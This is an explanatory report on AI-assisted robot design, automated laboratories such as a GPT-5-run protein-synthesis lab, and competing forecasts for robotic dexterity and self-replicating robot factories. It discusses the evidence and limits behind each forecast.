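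These lines are little help with a design that changes every two weeks, because a new leg may need new clamps, robot programs and inspections. Manufacturers often work out such details on a small pilot line first. China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026) describes a pilot line that can assemble a small research humanoid in two hours. The humanoid has to pass certification before a larger factory starts mass-producing it.

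### Designing something a robot can build

Another way to make assembly easier is to design the product for the robot that will build it. *Blox-Net* (Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a word such as "giraffe" and a list of the available 3D-printed blocks, and asked it to design a structure. The model specified each block's position and the stacking order. A simulator dropped each block into place, and if the block moved, the model got pictures of the problem and tried again. The model made ten designs and picked the one that looked most like the requested object.

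The designs often worked in simulation but left no room for error. A robot arm that placed a block a few millimetres off could knock over its neighbour. The researchers had software test positions within 15 millimetres of each block and move the block to the average of the positions that were stable and free of collisions. Using the same arm, camera and blocks, the robot attempted each of five designs ten times without this adjustment and ten times with it. It completed 14 of 50 structures without the adjustment and 48 of 50 with it.

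After each build, the robot could tip the blocks back into a tray and start again. People did not help with the building, but between builds they had to separate or turn some of the blocks, from 7% for a letter U to 34% for a shelf. The task was also easy, because the robot only had to lift simple solid blocks with a suction cup and set them down, with no screws, wires or moving parts. The physical builds measured how reliable the designs were, but the system didn't use the results to redesign them.

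A later system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds larger objects, such as chairs and shelves, from two types of ready-made part. One AI model generates a shape from a request, another decides where the components should go, and a robot assembles them (Assembly Magazine, 2025). People can ask for changes, and MIT's *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2026) describes a user who had the robot add panels to the seat. It also reports that more than 90% of participants in a user study preferred the system's designs to those from other methods. The parts can be taken apart and reused, which would make revisions cheap. However, a robot with motors and cables needs many more kinds of part.

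### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

Automated laboratories provide better evidence that an AI model can improve something through repeated physical tests. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of making a protein with cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells.

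GPT-5 chose the ingredients for each reaction. The robots used standard plastic plates with 384 small wells, enough for 78 mixtures with four copies of each, plus controls. Software rejected any plate design that the equipment couldn't run. The robots then dispensed the liquids, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

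The cost of cell-free protein synthesis fell to $422 per gram over six rounds in six months, 40% below the previous record of $698, and each litre yielded 27% more protein. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5 took three rounds and two months to set the record once it had a computer, web access and the relevant papers.

People did more than load the machines. In the first round, wells that should have been identical often differed by more than 40%. GPT-5 noted this, and staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients, and staff bought those that were for sale, but most of the enzymes on its list were unavailable.

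After the third round, staff switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the cell contents. At the same point, GPT-5 got its new tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results jumped in the next round, but because these changes came together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the staff. The new record comes from reactions that people ran by hand in small tubes.

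Even so, GPT-5 designed thousands of physical experiments per round and learned from the results. This was possible because every mixture was a list of volumes and every standard plate fitted the same machines, so a new experiment didn't require a new tool. A failed mixture wasted 20 microlitres of liquid. By contrast, if an agent changes the length of a robot's leg, somebody may have to make a new part, alter the clamps that hold it, reroute a cable and measure the robot again. A robot can also fail in many ways that a single brightness reading would not capture.

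### How long twenty revisions take

Twenty revisions would take 40 weeks if each took two weeks to make physically, but about 3.3 hours if each took ten minutes in simulation, which is roughly 2,000 times faster.

Faster design alone barely shortens the physical work. Suppose each two-week revision of the gripper includes seven days waiting for bought parts, two days making other parts, one day on assembly and wiring, one on calibration, two on testing and one on redesign. An AI model that does the redesign in minutes saves one day per revision, so 20 revisions take about 37 weeks instead of 40. If the workshop also keeps all the bought parts in stock, each revision takes six days and the project takes about 17 weeks.

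Simulation saves more time when it can replace most of the physical tests. A team that makes 16 revisions in simulation and four in the workshop needs a little over eight weeks. This works only if the simulator can reveal the faults, and the first simulator for the toy-brick robots could not.

Building several prototypes at once helps when the designer already knows which options to compare. Suppose the gripper's jaws might need a clearance of 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres. Testing five clearances one at a time takes ten weeks, but the workshop can print five pairs of jaws together and test them all in one two-week cycle. Parallel work also helps with slow tests. UBTECH tests every finished humanoid for more than four hours, and at the planned rate of one robot every ten minutes, the plant needs room to test at least 24 at the same time.

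Extra prototypes don't help when one fault hides the next. If a gripper's jaws stick, the team can't discover that its fingers break, and until the fingers are fixed, the team can't run it long enough to see the motor overheat. Building ten identical grippers wouldn't reveal the later faults, because the jaws would stick on all of them. If eight of the 20 revisions each depend on the result of the one before, the project takes at least 16 weeks however many prototypes the team builds. Building prototypes in parallel also takes more labor, since a technician who assembles one gripper a day needs a working week to assemble five.

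### Part variation, wear and misleading tests

A prototype may work only because its parts happened to fit well. Suppose the clearance around each of a gripper's two jaws averages 0.2 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a jaw sticks if its clearance is below 0.05. About 3% of jaws will stick, so about 6 in 100 grippers will have at least one bad jaw. A team that builds ten grippers would have a 54% chance of seeing no fault. Simulation can help if someone has measured how much real parts vary, because software can test thousands of slightly different parts in an afternoon.

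Wear takes longer to test. If a gripper has to survive a million grasps at five seconds each, the test takes 58 days. Ten grippers can make a million grasps between them in six days, which will reveal faults that appear early. But each will have made only 100,000, so the test won't show whether the gear teeth wear out after 500,000. Running the motor faster shortens the test, but the motor gets hotter and may fail for a reason that would never arise in normal use.

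Physical tests can also mislead if they differ from the final use. In the GPT-5 experiment, the mixture that made protein most cheaply in tubes produced 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because the small wells let in less oxygen. Another mixture produced 0.78 grams per litre in the plates but cost more per gram in tubes. Smith and colleagues therefore retested promising mixtures in larger containers.

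Small prototypes of machines have a similar problem. If a workshop prints a gripper finger at half size to save time and presses it with the force meant for the full-size part, the bending stress is four times as high, so the small finger may snap even though the full-size one would have held.

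## When wider physical competence might arrive

Forecasts of when capable robots will arrive range from two years to several decades away, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. One may mean a humanoid that can do any manual job, while another may mean a factory whose robots build more robots.

### Five milestones

| Milestone | What would count as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Using a documented commercial robot | A model connects to the robot and gets it to do simple jobs reliably |
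| Using an undocumented robot | A model works out how the machine responds and controls it without a manual |
| Dexterous work in new places | A robot does ordinary manual jobs in buildings it has never entered |
| Designing a working robot | A model designs the body, electronics and controller, and the finished machine does its job |
| Building robots at scale | Factories make large numbers of robots with little human labour |

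The milestones may not arrive in this order. A model can design a robot for people to build long before any robot can tidy a stranger's kitchen. A factory can also automate its assembly line with robots that can't handle unfamiliar places, because every part arrives in the same position.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive don't apply to any of these milestones unless the forecaster mentions robots. Software that matches the best experts at desk work would probably speed up robotics research, but it would not by itself give a robot better hands.

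### What forecasters have predicted

In November 2025, Anthropic made a prediction about unknown hardware based on progress in coding, but didn't say when it would come true. The prediction could refer to either of the first two milestones. By June 2026 a model could program a documented robot dog in minutes, but nobody appears to have predicted when models will be able to program an undocumented robot. Researchers who work on robot design expect models to improve at it as they did at coding, but they don't say when either.

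Most forecasts that give dates concern dexterous work. One of the most pessimistic comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace people at manual work within decades. The roboticist Benjie Holson estimated a shorter wait in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026), which interviewed many people in the industry, also expects a long wait.

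The boldest forecast of robots building robots comes from Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the California robotics lab Pantograph, in The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026).

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | September 2025 | Dexterous work | Humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use | Missing touch data and the slow path from laboratory to product |
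| Holson, in Scientific American | Early 2026 | Dexterous work | Home robots are at least six years away, revised from at least 15 | How quickly robots met Holson's own challenge |
| Understanding AI | About September 2026 | Dexterous work and wide use | Many years, maybe decades | Interviews and the history of self-driving cars |
| Gajewski, in The Economist | November 2026 | Building robots | A robot will assemble copies of itself in less than two years | AI can already plan the work, so only dexterity is missing |

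These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Brooks and Holson each gave only an earliest date, so both would be right if useful home robots first became profitable in 2037. The robot in Gajewski's forecast could assemble other robots like itself at a well-arranged workbench by late 2028 and still be useless in an unfamiliar home.

Several forecasters also have a commercial interest. Gajewski's lab develops robots, and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Holson now works at OpenAI, which plans to build humanoids, according to The Business Times' *My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix*.

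Anthropic's projection that robots will take 40 years to compete on cost for a tenth of job tasks is a forecast about prices, not about when robots will be able to do the work.

### Fifteen chores as a check on forecasts

Holson's forecasts are among the few in robotics that have been precise enough to check. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which Holson published in September 2025, set 15 tasks in five groups: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. Each group had a bronze, a silver and a gold task. To win a medal, a robot had to be the first to do the task without human control, in an uncut video at normal speed. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

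Holson chose tasks that seemed just beyond the methods of the time. Robots could fold towels because folding them requires no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. Spreading peanut butter or turning a key seemed to require more.

Holson expected a robot to get through a round-knob push door by December 2025. By mid-October, one from IHMC Robotics had done it in 18 seconds. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented ten of the tasks, including using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Scientific American counts 11, probably because it includes an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool. The company didn't count it because the rules forbade tools.

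Another company, Sunday Robotics, had a robot roll up matched socks, which brought the total to 12 of 15. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to 18 months, and wrote in January that nearly all had been completed about 15 months early.

Robots could therefore do these tasks once much sooner than Holson had expected, but that doesn't show how soon they could do them every day. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. At a 52% success rate, a robot has only a 14% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The robots also took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Brooks warned in Scientific American in 2026 that people who see a machine do one thing well mistakenly assume it has a person's general competence.

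In January 2026 three of the original tasks remained: entering a self-closing push door, peeling an orange without a tool, and hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. A stricter version of the key task was also open, in which the robot must use keys dropped into one hand without help from the other. The shirt is a useful test because Holson had predicted it would take 3 to 10 years, which meant sometime between 2028 and 2035. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, so better software alone would not have been enough.

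A robot may since have peeled an orange without a tool. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from Star Motion Era did so in 1 minute 47 seconds. The article summarizes another report and cites no confirmation from Holson, so the result is uncertain.

In January, Holson also set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting on a duvet cover, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Several require speed or strength, unlike most of the first set.

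More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the tasks. By mid-September, Figure's humanoids were making beds in rented homes. That comes close to one of the tasks, but Holson's version also requires a top and bottom sheet.

The slower second round could mean that the first set of tasks happened to suit existing methods. It could also mean that companies had other priorities. Entry is voluntary, so a missing video doesn't prove that robots can't do a task. Organised events should give a fairer comparison. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans for a range of humanoid challenges, involving the US standards agency NIST, at a conference in California from 6 to 9 December 2026.

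### Why the wait could be short

General-purpose models have become better at controlling robots with little robot-specific training. The Economist notes that OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra to interact with the physical world, yet the model can control a robot arm using video from the robot's point of view. If this continues, each new model will bring some physical skill as a by-product. In Anthropic's drone tests, average performance trailed the best single runs by about six months, so models might become reliable at a task fairly soon after they first succeed at it.

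The argument is strongest for documented robots and for design, where a model can write code, test it and try again. Gajewski adds a step that extends it to dexterous work. General models can already break a long job into actions and put them in order, so Gajewski argues that a robot will be able to do complex jobs as soon as it can perform each action reliably.

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, divides the work similarly. Gervet wants robotics companies to build models that handle five to ten minutes of physical work, and expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning.

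Understanding AI doubts that planning and movement can be separated cleanly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. A person who takes off a cupboard door and finds rotten wood behind it will stop following the original instructions. If one model moves the arm and another makes the plan, the discovery has to reach the planning model. GPT-6 Astra already had this kind of trouble in simulation, where the robot dropped objects when the model took back control from a trained policy.

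Memory is part of the problem. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much for a model to keep in its working memory. Physical Intelligence's method compresses old observations into text, which lets its robots remember up to 15 minutes, long enough to make a sandwich but not to rebuild an engine.

Better software can probably improve both the handover and the memory. Gajewski's other assumption, that reliable dexterity will arrive within two years, is harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra completed only about 11% of simulated tasks that required precise contact, and trained policies were not good at them either.

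AI could also bring wider physical competence sooner by speeding up robotics research. Coding agents already write drivers, run training experiments and correct simulators. But when Physical Intelligence prepared its robots for Holson's tasks, most of the work was collecting data. People steered the robots for up to nine hours on most tasks, and faster programming would not have shortened that time.

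Recent results may remove much of this limit. On 20 August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI followed with a model that learns tasks up to ten minutes long from a single video. If these methods work well outside the companies' own tests, people will spend minutes instead of hours teaching a robot each task, and faster programming will matter much more.

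### Factories that make more factories

The argument for very fast production comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that robots and factories could multiply by making more robots and factories. Today a company can buy machines faster than it can find people to run them, but if robots did all the work, each year's output would include the next year's workforce.

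The growth works like compound interest. Let r be the value of the equipment that a robot economy makes in a year, as a share of the equipment it already has. Let s be the share of this output that it keeps for further growth, and d the share of its equipment that wears out. Then:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (s × r − d)

Suppose the robots and factories make equipment worth 80% of their own value each year and lose 10% of their value to wear. If all the new equipment is used to expand production, their total value grows at a rate of 70% a year and doubles in about one year. If half of the output goes to customers instead, doubling takes 2.3 years.

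Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year for fully automated factories using today's physical technology. It expected AI to direct human workers before then, which it thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In a much later stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same three stages, including the case for weekly doubling times and the limits set by natural resources.

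The time it takes to double the number of robots could shorten because manufacturers learn as they produce more. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings, which multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, would take 4.5 years instead of ten. The doubling time would reach one week after about 18 doublings, when there would be more than 200,000 times as many robots as at the start. Shortages of metals, energy or land could easily stop the growth before then.

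Forethought's one-year estimate is for how fast robots could be built at scale, and it applies only once AI can do all the thinking and robots can do all the physical work. It is not a forecast of when that will happen, so someone who expects dexterity to take twenty years can accept Forethought's reasoning and still expect a long wait. In the earlier stage, humans do the physical work, so production could speed up before robots become dexterous.

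The best reply to the fast estimate is that the slowest essential input limits growth. If robots can make everything except their computer chips, and chip output doubles every four years, robot output will soon double only every four years too. The same applies to magnets, electricity and permission to build. Forethought's estimate requires robots to take over whole supply chains, which is much harder than automating final assembly in a robot factory.

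Growth is far slower in ordinary market forecasts. Grand View Research, a market research firm cited by The Business Times in October 2026, expects the market for personal and household robots to grow from $22.1 billion in 2026 to $90.9 billion in 2033. That is about 22% a year, or a doubling every 3.4 years. The forecast measures sales in dollars, so the number of robots could grow faster if prices fall. It also doesn't assume that robots will start building other robots.

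### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Brooks argues that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data, since videos of hands show movements but not forces. Neural networks learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge collections of examples, but he points out that in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that suited the task. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, which people can't yet record, send or replay as they do sound.

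A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person drops matches and takes about four times as long.

Holson shared much of this view until Physical Intelligence's results changed his mind. The company's robots had no force sensors, yet they turned a key and spread peanut butter. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist can reveal forces indirectly, because it shows the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread. More demonstrations made up for the missing sense well enough for the robots to succeed about half the time.

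This is good evidence that many household chores need less touch than roboticists thought, but weaker evidence about jobs where the robot can't see its fingers. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job, Brooks replied that her work doesn't require the dexterity of a factory worker or nurse. He gave the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket, recognising the objects there and taking out the right one. A wrist camera would help little with that, or with a connector hidden deep inside a machine.

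Physical Intelligence also trained its robots on recordings of people operating them by remote control, so the data included the robots' own movements. Brooks mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which planned to train robots on ordinary video of people. Figure's tests in 30 homes therefore address his criticism more directly. Pretraining on such video raised the success rate from about 9% to 56%, but the robots also needed separate data for each chore, so the tests don't show that video of people is enough.

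### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a related argument about the amount of data. He starts with the text and pictures used to train large AI models, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view in full.

The text alone can account for most of that. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 90,000 years to read them.

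Robots need video combined with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet contains almost none. The largest dataset from remotely controlled robots held about one year of experience in August 2025, and many people and robots had collected it in under a year. At that rate:

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years

Goldberg doesn't expect general-purpose robots to take that long. The calculation is meant to show that remote control can't produce the necessary data at its current rate. It concerns dexterous work, for which Goldberg considers simulation and online video unreliable substitutes. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but an error of less than a millimetre in how a gripper touches a glass can determine whether the glass falls. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet extract precise finger movements and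 forces from it.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that robots need as much data as language models did. A vision-language-action model starts with a network that has already learned from text and images what a teapot is, so it only has to learn how to move it. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks. Its comparison model, which had learned from text and images but not from earlier robot data, completed none of the tasks and only 9% of the steps. So robot data is essential, but far less than 100,000 years of it was enough to succeed about half the time.

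Working reliably in new places may take much more data. Holson estimates that each step towards handling new tables, lighting and objects takes about ten times as much.

The rate of collection has also risen. Figure's library of everyday video, for example, reportedly gains about 2,100 years of footage a year. At that rate it would reach 100,000 years of footage in 48 years, or in less than six if the rate doubled every year. The videos show people and don't include motor commands, so Goldberg's doubts about video still apply. Physical Intelligence published research in December 2025 on how robots learn from human video, and says this ability emerges as its models get larger. If larger models can make up for the missing commands, closing the gap depends mostly on money.

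Goldberg's solution is to put robots to work and save the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had collected 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines combine trained networks with conventional engineering, which makes them reliable enough to sell before they can do a wide range of tasks. Human operators help when a machine drops a package.

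A large fleet would close the gap quickly. If 100,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record about 83,000 years of experience in one year. Most of it would be repetitive, however, and a robot that sorts packages all day learns little about cooking. Goldberg therefore suggests moving from each job to a similar one, as Ambi did in going from sorting packages to stacking them. How soon wider physical competence arrives depends on whether companies can find enough profitable jobs for robots that aren't yet general.

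### From a demonstration to a product

Robots may still take years to reach customers after the data problem is solved. Brooks has rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years, which is one basis for the forecast of more than ten years for humanoids. Self-driving cars took longer. Waymo's cars were on roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. If home robots take as long after Physical Intelligence's December 2025 demonstrations, people could buy useful ones in about 2040. Holson's minimum of six years would move that date to 2032.

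Understanding AI also compares robots with self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade after that promise, Waymo's taxis operate in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Handling rare situations, resolving legal objections and maintaining a fleet all took longer than early demonstrations had suggested.

Humanoid robot companies currently look for jobs that vary too much for conventional machines but not too much for their models. In May 2026, a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, though the company says newer installations are twice as fast. Each new product also required about five minutes of training. That is manageable in a warehouse but would be harder in a house, which contains thousands of objects and regularly gains new ones.

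Some mechanical faults also appear only after long use. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids, after thousands of steps without trouble, fell over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing until crouching pulled out a cable, and straightening the leg pushed the cable back in. Heat also limits how long a robot can work. According to a robotics analyst in July 2026, Unitree's G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs 10 minutes to cool, so it is available for between a third and three-fifths of the time.

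Legs also make robots dangerous. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that keeping it upright then takes at least eight times as much energy. Some of that energy goes into fast-moving legs when the robot stumbles. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot.

In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone writing on behalf of Agility called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time until a humanoid can safely leave its enclosure in a factory. That would be around autumn 2027. About a year after the essay, Agility still kept its robots away from people, but it planned to change this soon by having them slow down or stop when anyone approaches.

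The comparison with cars has limits, because a robot that drops a towel does much less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Companies can therefore sell household robots before they are nearly perfect. They can also avoid the danger of a robot falling by replacing its legs with wheels, as Brooks and Holson both favour. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, many with wheels and simple grippers. The Economist expects the first general-purpose robots to do mainly undemanding work, perhaps at home.

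A few companies say they will start putting robots into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expects these trials to be limited and some to rely heavily on remote operators. 1X, whose humanoid is light and yields when it bumps into something, is excluding families with young children from its tests.
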